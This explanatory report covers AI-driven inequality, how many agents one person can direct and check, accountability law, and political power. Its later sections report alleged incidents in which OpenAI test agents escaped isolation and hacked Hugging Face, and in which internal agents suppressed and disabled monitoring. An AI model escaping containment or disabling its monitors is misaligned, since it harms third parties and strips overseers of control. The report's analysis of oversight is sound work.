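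Share prices have such a large effect because ownership is so uneven. Lichtenberg reports Morgan Stanley estimates that the top fifth of earners have $49.8 trillion in shares and $8.3 trillion a year in labour income, while the bottom two-fifths have $1.7 trillion in shares and $1.8 trillion a year in labour income. A 10% rise in share prices would therefore be worth 60% of annual labour income to the top fifth and about 9% to the bottom two-fifths. Most of the people who gained would have made no decisions about AI.

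Labour's share of income also fits the ownership prediction. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts it at 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But AI is probably not the main reason for the latest fall. Labour's share falls whenever the price of output rises faster than the labour cost of producing it. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, businesses raised their prices by 4.7%, while their labour cost per unit of output rose by 1.4%. Hourly pay rose by 3.6%, so with the same pay and prices, labour's share would have fallen even without productivity growth. Morgan Stanley's economists attributed that quarter's jump in company profits to higher prices rather than AI.

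The official measure also doesn't separate judgment from ownership among people who work for themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can't observe how much of their income is pay for work, so it assumes they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Suppose the owner of an unincorporated business works 2,000 hours a year and makes $1 million by directing AI agents unusually well. If employees in her sector earn $50 an hour, the Bureau would count $100,000 as labour income and the other $900,000 as a return to capital. If many such businesses appeared, labour's measured share could fall because judgment had become more valuable.

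### Other causes of rising top shares

Even a correct measure of top wealth would not show how much of the rise AI caused. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent increase mainly to three years of strong stock market gains. AI is one reason for those gains, but share prices also depend on interest rates. If investors expect a share to pay $5 a year forever and want a 5% return, they will pay $100 for it. If falling interest rates lead them to accept 4%, they will pay $125, making the owner 25% richer even though the company earns no more.

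Taxes can move income between categories and between years. When a government taxes profits more lightly than wages, business owners have a reason to pay themselves less salary and take more profit. Executives who expect taxes to rise next year may exercise stock options early, which makes top incomes look unusually high this year and unusually low the next.

Krugman has pointed out that labour's share of income was already falling before the AI investment boom. The gap between top pay in industrial science and university pay was also already widening in every field. A researcher who compared only 2001 with 2026 would wrongly attribute all of these changes to AI.

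Stock market gains can also reverse. According to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. In the first quarter of 2026, stocks held by the richest 0.1% lost about $350 billion. A longer fall would lower the richest households' share of wealth even if the same people kept directing the same AI systems.

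### The case that AI will not widen inequality

In *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, Atkinson (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues that AI companies can't capture most of the economy's income because they sell a tool to other firms and have to compete for customers. He says plumbers, nurses and many others will keep their jobs. Where AI replaces well-paid professionals such as lawyers, he argues, their clients will pay less and fewer people will earn high incomes, which reduces inequality. The largest incomes go to sports stars and hedge fund managers in winner-take-all markets, which he thinks AI won't change.

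So far, he is right about jobs. Barr found little evidence of economy-wide job losses from AI, and the Apollo study found no significant change in employment even in occupations exposed to AI. The falling price of AI in 2026 also supports his point about competition.

But cheap AI can still enrich the owners of the firms that buy it, as in the earlier example of the novice, the veteran and the owner. Inequality could also rise a good deal without three or four companies taking three-quarters of the economy's output, the extreme outcome Atkinson dismisses.

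His argument about lawyers works only if clients receive the savings. In a hypothetical town, ten lawyers earn $200,000 each and ninety other workers earn $50,000 each. Software replaces five of the lawyers, who take $50,000 jobs. If competition makes the software almost free, the town's clients save $1 million and the top tenth's share of income falls from 31% to 22%. If one of the remaining lawyers owns the software and charges $1 million for it, the top tenth's share rises to 33%. The town loses five high-wage jobs in both cases.

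The Beijing results partly support Atkinson, since pay fell in neighbourhoods with many exposed, well-educated workers. The Apollo results count against him, because the highest-paid quarter of workers had no significant loss while the lowest-paid lost the most.

His weakest claim is the one about winner-take-all markets. Figures from Akcigit and colleagues show that AI research became such a market within about a decade. Only a few hundred people are at the top, so this has hardly affected national inequality, but it shows that a new technology can create superstars in a profession that had few. The same could happen among managers who direct AI agents.

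### Separating pay for judgment from returns on ownership

Existing statistics mix income from judgment with income from ownership because the same people often receive both. A founder may hold shares and make the big decisions, and a star researcher may be paid mostly in shares. To separate the two, researchers would need to link tax records on pay and share ownership to records of who directs which projects. They could then look for the differences in the table.

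| What researchers could examine | If the premium is for judgment | If it is a return on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Share-based pay, valued at the price on the day of the promise | Top pay still rises steeply | Most of the rise disappears |
| Founders who decide and heirs who own similar shares but don't | Founders earn more in total | Both earn about the same |
| A decision-maker who dies or retires unexpectedly | The firm's profits fall and stay lower | Profits hardly change |
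| AI that learns to choose as well as the decision-maker | The decision-maker's pay falls | Owners' income holds up or rises |

Unexpected departures would be especially informative, because most people choose when to leave. A director who resigns because a project looks likely to fail might later seem to have been indispensable, whereas a sudden illness is unrelated to the project's prospects. Researchers would still have to compare the firm with similar firms that lost nobody, since losing any senior person causes some disruption.

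The results for AI researchers would be harder to interpret, because employers may pay them for knowing a rival's trade secrets as well as for their judgment. A premium for secrets should shrink the longer a researcher has been away from a leading laboratory, while a premium for judgment should last. Comparing the pay of researchers who joined a rival immediately with that of similar researchers whose contracts made them wait a year could help separate the two.

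## How much AI work one person can direct and check

A research director who runs a thousand AI agents over an eight-hour day has about half a minute for each. If directing an agent usefully takes longer, human attention limits how much work one person can control, and an organisation has to share the decisions among more people. Spans of control in firms are a poor guide to this limit because they mostly describe people supervising people. Engineers who study how people supervise robots have worked on it more directly.

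### Fan-out

Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. One is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the other is roughly how much of a person's time it then needs:

fan-out = time unattended / time needing attention + 1

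Suppose an AI agent works alone for 60 minutes, and its supervisor then needs 5 minutes to review the result and set the next task. While that agent works, she can attend to 12 others, so she can direct 13 in all. If each agent instead works alone for 480 minutes and needs 30 minutes of review, she can direct 17. The agents work alone for eight times as long, but the number she can direct grows by less than a third because each review takes six times as long. If each review took 40 minutes, she could still direct only 13.

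Longer tasks therefore won't necessarily let one person direct many more agents. The best agents can now finish tasks that would take a person a week, but one person can direct more of them only if review time grows more slowly than the time the agents spend working alone, and it may not. Writing instructions also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but instructing it could take more effort than its independence saved. An agent with a week-long task may likewise need a long brief.

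A supervisor can direct more work without supervising more agents. If newer agents do five times as much work in an hour, a supervisor with 13 agents directs five times as much work as before.

### Why real spans fall short of the formula

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, treat the formula as an ideal upper limit because it leaves out the time machines spend waiting for help. People solve complex problems one at a time, so machines that need help form a queue. A supervisor may also fail to notice that a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the time each machine needs attention. If each agent in the second example waits 30 minutes for its supervisor, her span falls from 17 to 480/(30 + 30) + 1, or 9.

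Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with a simulation in which one person supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones a person could handle by up to 67%, mainly because operators didn't notice problems. The cut was still 36% under management by exception, where the machines handle routine matters and the person steps in only when something seems wrong. They also cite studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The supervisor with 17 agents is busy all the time, and she could supervise only about 12 if she were to stay below 70%.

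An AI agent can usually wait for a person's attention more safely than a drone can, since a finished report can sit overnight. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep doing the wrong work until somebody notices.

A supervisor's span also depends on trust. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In their study, the two most common older formulas overestimated how many robots people managed, and the more these two durations differed, the further people fell below the maximum. If agents can work reliably for eight hours but their supervisor interrupts each one every two hours, for 30 minutes each time, she can direct only 5 of them instead of 17. More trust would widen her span without any improvement in the AI. Misplaced trust would also widen it, but errors would go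 uncaught.

### A limit set by consequential decisions

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a different limit. Each subordinate takes up a share c of a manager's time, so the manager can supervise at most 1/c people. AI reduces the routine part of that share, such as scheduling and progress reports, but leaves the part that the manager spends on consequential decisions:

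c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

- c₀ is the share of the manager's time that each subordinate takes up before AI.
- f is the floor, the share that consequential decisions still take up however good the AI is.
- K is how much AI the firm uses for coordination, and γ is how effective it is. Together, 1 + γK is the factor by which AI cuts the routine part.

Suppose c₀ is 0.1 and f is 0.02. A tenfold cut in the routine part reduces c to 0.02 + 0.08/10, or 0.028, and the span rises from 10 to about 36. Further cuts can bring the span closer to 50 but never past it. With no floor, the same tenfold cut would raise the span to 100, and further cuts would keep raising it.

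| Cut in routine coordination | Span with a floor of 0.02 | Share of a full team's claim on the manager's time that goes to consequential decisions | Span with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20% | 10 |
| Tenfold | 36 | 71% | 100 |
| Hundredfold | 48 | 96% | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 100% | No limit |

A floor also keeps a minimum number of people in charge. Without one, a single manager would eventually be enough. An organisation with 1,000 workers, whose managers also have managers, needs about 111 managers at a span of 10 and 29 at a span of 36. If the span can't exceed 50, it always needs at least 20.

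Farach counts a decision towards the floor only if it is consequential and nobody can easily try out the alternatives first. At a newspaper, for example, AI can write up minor news items, while the choice to publish a disputed story stays with an editor. If agents could easily run small versions of all ten candidate projects, the research director could compare the results, and the choice would take less of her judgment. If each trial took years, she would have to choose without seeing the results.

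Farach acknowledges that the floor is an assumption nobody has measured. The paper's own illustration uses different numbers, a starting value of 0.3 and a floor of 0.06, which give a ceiling of about 17. A test by Pan and colleagues gives Farach's model some support. AI models had to choose between ways of continuing a piece of work, and they chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0% of the time when it would emerge only after substantial further work. However, the test did not measure how long managers take to make such choices. Training also improved the AI models' performance, so the floor may fall over time.

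How many agents one person can direct also depends on whether consequential decisions increase with the number of subordinates or the number of projects. Farach assumes they increase with subordinates, and notes that a fixed duty for each project would not by itself limit how many subordinates a person can direct. A director with a thousand agents on one project might face the same few big decisions as a director with a hundred, but would face far more if each agent worked on an unrelated project. With AI agents, attention may therefore limit the number of different projects one person controls more than the size of each project.

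### What the floor means for managers' pay

In Farach's model, managers receive a fixed share of what their teams produce, and firms give larger teams to managers with wider spans. Pay then rises with span raised to the power of labour's share of a team's output, which Farach sets at 0.65.

Suppose two managers have the same floor of 0.02, but AI cuts the routine work tenfold for one and threefold for the other. Their spans are 36 and 21, and the first earns about 39% more. As AI improves, both spans approach the ceiling of 50 and the gap closes. With no floor, their spans would be 100 and 30, the first would earn 2.2 times as much, and the gap would keep growing.

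Lasting differences in pay come from differences in the floors. A manager with a floor of 0.02 can eventually supervise 50 people, while one with a floor of 0.04 can supervise 25. The first then earns 57% more, however well either uses AI. Before managers reach these limits, the pay gap can temporarily exceed its final level if those with low floors also approach their limits faster. In one of Farach's simulations, the Gini coefficient of pay among 20 managers reached 0.28 before falling to 0.23.

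This is a weaker form of the superstar view, because small differences in the use of AI eventually stop mattering. But the floor measures only the time a manager spends on decisions. The model leaves out whether the decisions are right, so a manager who decides quickly but badly gets the same wide span and high pay as an equally quick manager who decides well.

### Checking as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu find the limit in checking results. They compare the cost of having AI do a task, which falls as computing power grows, with the cost of checking the result, which depends on human time:

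cost of checking = w × t / S

Here w is what the checker earns, t is how long it takes to learn whether a result is right, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. Experienced people can judge sooner, but they charge more. If someone with twice the experience charges 1.5 times as much, checking costs 25% less, but if they charge three times as much, it costs 50% more.

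Even someone who understands the work well enough to judge one agent's output may not have time to judge the output of a hundred.

Firms may use AI work that nobody has checked. Suppose an agent writes a report for $5 that a person would write for $500, and checking it properly costs $400. If the firm expects errors in an unchecked report to cost it $150, its expected total is $155 without a check and at least $405 with one, so it skips the check. If the same errors would cost its customers another $1,000, checking would be worthwhile overall, but the firm has little reason to pay for it.

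The supply of good checkers could also shrink, because junior staff gain experience by doing routine work that AI is taking over. That would make human checkers more valuable. But developers can use experts' corrections to train AI to do the checking, which would make human checkers less necessary. Catalini, Hui and Wu suggest replacing some of the lost experience with practice on simulated cases.

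Limits on how much one person can check don't necessarily spread decisions among more people. Catalini and his co-authors think the best checkers may gather in a few firms with enough capital to guarantee AI's work. If 50 checkers worked for two firms, the heads of those firms could decide which work the checkers reviewed and to what standard.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat the limit as depending partly on how the work is designed. They distinguish the number of agents that a coordinating agent can manage from the number that a human expert can oversee "without excessive fatigue, and with an acceptably low error rate". They consider it crucial to establish the second number, and expect it to depend on the task and on how much reliability matters compared with cost. Oversight takes less effort when a test can confirm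 the result and when people can undo a mistake. For instance, drafting an email needs less oversight than sending one.

Tomašev and colleagues propose breaking each job into smaller parts until every part has a precise test. In the fan-out formula, this would shorten the time each job needs a person's attention. The method suits a computer program, which developers can test piece by piece, better than it suits the research director's choice, because every experiment in a project could pass its tests even though the project wasn't worth doing. They also warn that reading long records of an AI's reasoning and switching between tasks make errors harder to spot. Thirty minutes on each of 17 unrelated jobs may therefore catch fewer errors than the same time on 17 similar ones.

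### How closely people review agents' work

Most of the evidence comes from programming. Programmers propose changes to shared software in pull requests, which record who commented on a change before it was accepted.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular public projects. They found no recorded review for 61%, and AI alone had reviewed most of the rest. By their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 16%.

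People's own pull requests also received little human review, so the lack of review for agents' pull requests does not by itself show a collapse of human oversight. The table uses the same study's counts for projects that had pull requests from both agents and people.

| Who reviewed the pull request | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 29% | 35% |
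| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |
| People and AI | 24% | 14% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests by AI agents and 31% of those by other people. However, about a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's work. Giving such instructions is closer to directing work than to checking it.

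These records can both miss and overstate human review. The person who started an agent may have read its code without leaving a comment, and Duma and colleagues counted remarks as short as "thanks" as review.

The lack of review may also have been partly temporary. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked accepted pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of those from agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for people's pull requests. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

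When people do review AI's code, they may put more work into the review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could be due to careful reviewers or poor code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than people's did, although projects accepted them sooner. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' work, so studies disagree about whether it gets more discussion than people's work or less.

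There is less evidence from inside AI companies, and it is more worrying. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. The paper points out that a person can do all three without understanding the work. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

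Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, says the company is working towards a stage of AI use in which "Hundreds to thousands of agents run; you steer by intent and monitor by exception." Cummings and Mitchell found that unnoticed problems still cut an operator's capacity by 36% under this kind of supervision. Individual remarks can't show how common such habits are. However, Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. That commenting rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents.

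### Checking a sample

A supervisor who can't check everything can check some results at random. Suppose the research director receives 1,000 results and checks 44. If 10% of the results are flawed, she has a 99% chance of finding at least one flaw. If only one result is flawed, her chance of finding it is 4.4%. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal widespread problems, but it will probably miss a single disastrous mistake.

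Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and the people responsible for it have to explain, without AI's help, how it works. If they can't, the company must hold back any system that depends on the work until they can. If staff would fail a quarter of such audits, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. A few auditors could therefore discover a widespread loss of understanding in a large laboratory, although they would miss most individual gaps.

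### AI that checks AI

AI can do much of the checking, and often does in public software projects, which lets one person supervise more agents. If each task takes an agent eight hours and a supervisor spends 30 minutes reviewing the result, she can supervise 17 agents. If an AI checker also examines each result and cuts her review to 10 minutes, she can supervise 49.

A person still has to judge how reliable the AI checker is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 results contain serious errors. A checker that misses a tenth of them lets 5 through. A checker with the same blind spots as the agents, perhaps because they run on the same model, might miss 60% and let 30 through. The supervisor can't tell which checker is better from the lists of approved results alone. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that AI checking can create false confidence this way, because the share of work that seems to have passed a check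 stays high while real quality falls.

She could plant errors and count how many the checker catches. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which companies test whether their oversight systems would catch an AI told to sabotage experiments. With 100 planted errors, one checker would miss about 10 and the other about 60. Such tests work only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Planting realistic errors is feasible in code but much harder in the choice of research projects, because perhaps nobody knows in advance what a bad choice looks like.

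Testing the AI checker also takes about the same amount of work whether it checks 50 agents or 50,000. Like Farach's decisions that come with each project, this work is fixed, so it does little to limit how many agents one person can oversee. AI checking could therefore concentrate judgment further, in the few people who decide what the checker looks for and how many errors are acceptable. They would resemble the bank's policy team, whose values the software applied to every payment.

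### Directing and overseeing

Directing agents means choosing their tasks and accepting or rejecting their results. Overseeing them well means checking enough of their work to catch serious errors. A person can direct almost any number of agents by spending less time on each. If each agent works alone for 480 minutes, a supervisor who spends 120 minutes on each result can direct 5 agents, one who spends 30 minutes can direct 17, and one who spends one minute can direct 481.

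Attention therefore limits how much AI work one person can check, but hardly limits how much she can formally control. A company with 481 agents needs 29 supervisors if it requires 30-minute reviews, but only one if it accepts a quick glance at each result. That one supervisor formally makes every decision, but if she approves nearly all of the results unread, she has little real authority over them, like the manager who examined four of forty proposals. She still decides what the agents work on, which may be the more important choice.

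At $200,000 each, the other 28 supervisors would cost $5.6 million a year. The company will spend that only if it expects unchecked errors to cost more, or if someone requires it to. A rule that somebody must be able to explain each important piece of work, as in the comprehension audits, would force the company to employ more people, because nobody could explain the work of 481 agents after spending a minute on each.

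## Who answers when a few people direct many AI systems

A supervisor who approves the results of hundreds of AI agents has put her name to every result, even if she only glanced at each one. People disagree about what her approval means when a result does harm. Some think having fewer deciders makes responsibility clearer, because there are fewer people to hold to account. Others think responsibility becomes nominal, because nobody can know what thousands of agents did.

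### A manager who checks 2%

Suppose AI agents at a bank prepare 1,000 loan decisions. The manager checks a random 20, finds nothing wrong and approves the whole batch. Three of the 1,000 contain serious errors. The chance that all three are among the 980 decisions she didn't check is

(980/1,000) × (979/999) × (978/998) ≈ 0.94

so a sample of this size misses every error about 94% of the time.

The bank can easily find out who approved the three bad loans, because the manager's name is the only one in the log. If 30 loan officers had made the decisions, the bank might have had to question three of them, but each would have read the file and could have explained the decision. The manager can explain only the 20 decisions she checked.

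She can still explain why she checked only 20 decisions. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors, she would have had to check 631. At half an hour each, that takes about eight working weeks, while 20 checks take ten hours. If she chose to stop at 20, she accepted the risk of missing every error, but if her employer gave her two days for the batch, the employer accepted that risk.

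Her responsibility also depends on how common the errors are. If 100 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, 20 checks would reveal at least one error 88% of the time, so a manager who approved many such batches would probably be ignoring errors she had found. If each weekly batch had only three errors, she would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one within 50 weeks. Once she had found one, she couldn't say that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

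### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Yet early news coverage blamed the accident mainly on human error.

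Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the automatic system handed control to the pilots, who reacted wrongly. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

An operator can be in a moral crumple zone and still be partly at fault. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off. The safety driver may also have been watching a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

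Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Her cases illustrate how public blame can be misplaced, but not how often, and she doesn't examine legal liability.

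After a scandal, the bank's manager could easily end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over. The bank and the company that supplied the agents could both point out that a human had approved every loan.

### When it is fair to blame the overseer

Elish's cases suggest that it is fair to blame an overseer only if they have information, time, competence, and the authority to stop the system, though she doesn't set out such a test herself.

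| What the overseer needs | What went wrong in Elish's cases | What the bank's manager would need |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Three Mile Island's operators had no direct reading of the cooling water | Records of what the agents did and how often earlier decisions proved wrong |
| Time | The Air France crew had less than five minutes | Enough hours to check a sample that would probably reveal serious errors |
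| Authority to stop | Three Mile Island's managers, not its operators, decided whether to shut down for repairs | The right to hold back a batch without being punished for the delay |
| Competence | Two of the three Air France pilots had mostly flown highly automated aircraft | Enough experience of lending to recognise a bad decision |

The manager's employer controls most of these things. If it withholds one, much of the responsibility should pass to the people who made that choice. The manager keeps some responsibility if she knowingly signs a false statement that she has reviewed the whole batch.

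Supporters of naming one responsible person can reply that doing so improves oversight, because a manager who expects to answer personally will demand more time or refuse to sign. This works only if she can refuse without losing her job. Otherwise, the bank can replace her with somebody who will sign, and the bank then has someone to blame but no better oversight.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act includes versions of all these conditions except time. *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

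These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. The delay covers AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the rules will apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. A European bank therefore has another year before Article 14 applies to its lending agents. An ordinary company that uses agents to write code may never have to comply, because most programming isn't a high-risk use.

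Article 14 also doesn't specify how much work an overseer must check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that effective oversight is hard to define and that testing for compliance will be complex. Technical standards could help, but by October only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had been published, and it covers quality management.

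Article 14, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, requires at least two competent people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. Governments that consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities. For other decisions, one person may oversee any number of systems, as long as the oversight is effective.

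British banking law focuses on identifying who is responsible. Since 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager, but only if they show that he or she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Three missed errors wouldn't be enough unless the regulator also showed that the manager's precautions, such as checking only 20 loans in 1,000, were unreasonable.

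The manager who approves the loans may be too junior to count as a senior manager. If so, the regime would hold the executive in charge of lending responsible. The executive is more likely to control the budget for checking, so this rule makes a moral crumple zone less likely. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system, because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance from its supplier that the system was ready. An executive who accepts an AI supplier's assurances without testing them could face a similar case.

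American company law is much more lenient towards directors. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have recognised a duty of oversight since the *Caremark* case of 1996. Directors breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring the warnings it produces. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2023, a lower court held that senior executives have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

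A board that never asked for reports on its AI agents might therefore be liable, while one that read the reports and made an honest but poor decision probably wouldn't be. These claims belong to the company, so shareholders usually bring them on its behalf, and any damages go to it rather than to the people the AI agents harmed.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without their overseers' knowledge while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of experimental models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face says the intruders accessed five customer datasets. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself,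 days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment.

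California also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing, didn't follow its own policies, and misled the public about how closely it monitored the tests. No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI accepts that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them, but it objects to being singled out. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson saying that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. The company says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. OpenAI also said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI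 After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The point about other laboratories could help either California or OpenAI. If the whole industry knew that agents could escape from tests, OpenAI could have foreseen it too. But if no laboratory knows how to prevent escapes, better safeguards might not have stopped this attack. California could answer that OpenAI still chose to run the tests, and could have used fewer agents or waited for a more secure environment. OpenAI could argue that a developer must remove some safeguards to learn what a model can do. That would explain the missing safeguards, but not why the company noticed the attack so late.

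Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Attorney General Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Bonta added that the people who create and operate the machines must accept responsibility for what they do. But the complaint names only the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and no individuals. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants whom the state may identify later.

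This avoids a moral crumple zone, but it leaves open who inside the company made the decisions that mattered. Florida, by contrast, named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant in June in a separate suit over ChatGPT's effects on its users, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold him personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. To hold an executive responsible for the Hugging Face attack, a state would need similar evidence of what that person knew and decided.

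That evidence may be hard to find. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

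OpenAI may not know everything its agents did either. Johnson reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A court can hold a company responsible without knowing what every agent did, but incomplete records make it harder to work out which employee could have stopped the agents.

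The financial penalties could be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, or two years' pay for one supervisor at the $200,000 salary in the earlier example. A court might count many more violations if it decided that OpenAI had misled each user separately. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which could cost far more than the penalties.

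## How control over AI work can become political power

California can sue OpenAI because a state can still compel a company to obey. If control over AI work gave a few people in a company or government enough political power, courts and legislatures might no longer be able to restrain them.

### From economic to political concentration

Several steps separate the two kinds of concentration, and the evidence is much better for the early ones.

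| Step | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A few people control a large amount of AI work | Good for the leading developers, weak for the firms that use their models |
| That control makes them richer | Good for owners, though AI is only one cause of the rise in top wealth |
| Wealth gives them political influence | Good, though political scientists disagree about how much |
| AI lets them act without many people's cooperation | Mostly theory, with a few relevant experiments |
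| Courts, legislatures and rivals fail to stop them | None so far |

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the views of Americans at different income levels. Once they accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, average citizens' views made almost no difference to the outcome. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* that affluent and middle-income people had agreed on about nine-tenths of these proposals. Where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. "Affluent" here means people around the top tenth of incomes, so neither study measures the influence of a few billionaires.

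AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. But donors still depend on legislators, officials and voters to get the policies they want.

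### Why leaders have needed other people

Anyone who gives an order relies on others to carry it out, and they can refuse, leak or leave. In August 1991, hard-liners trying to seize power in the Soviet Union wanted a KGB special unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

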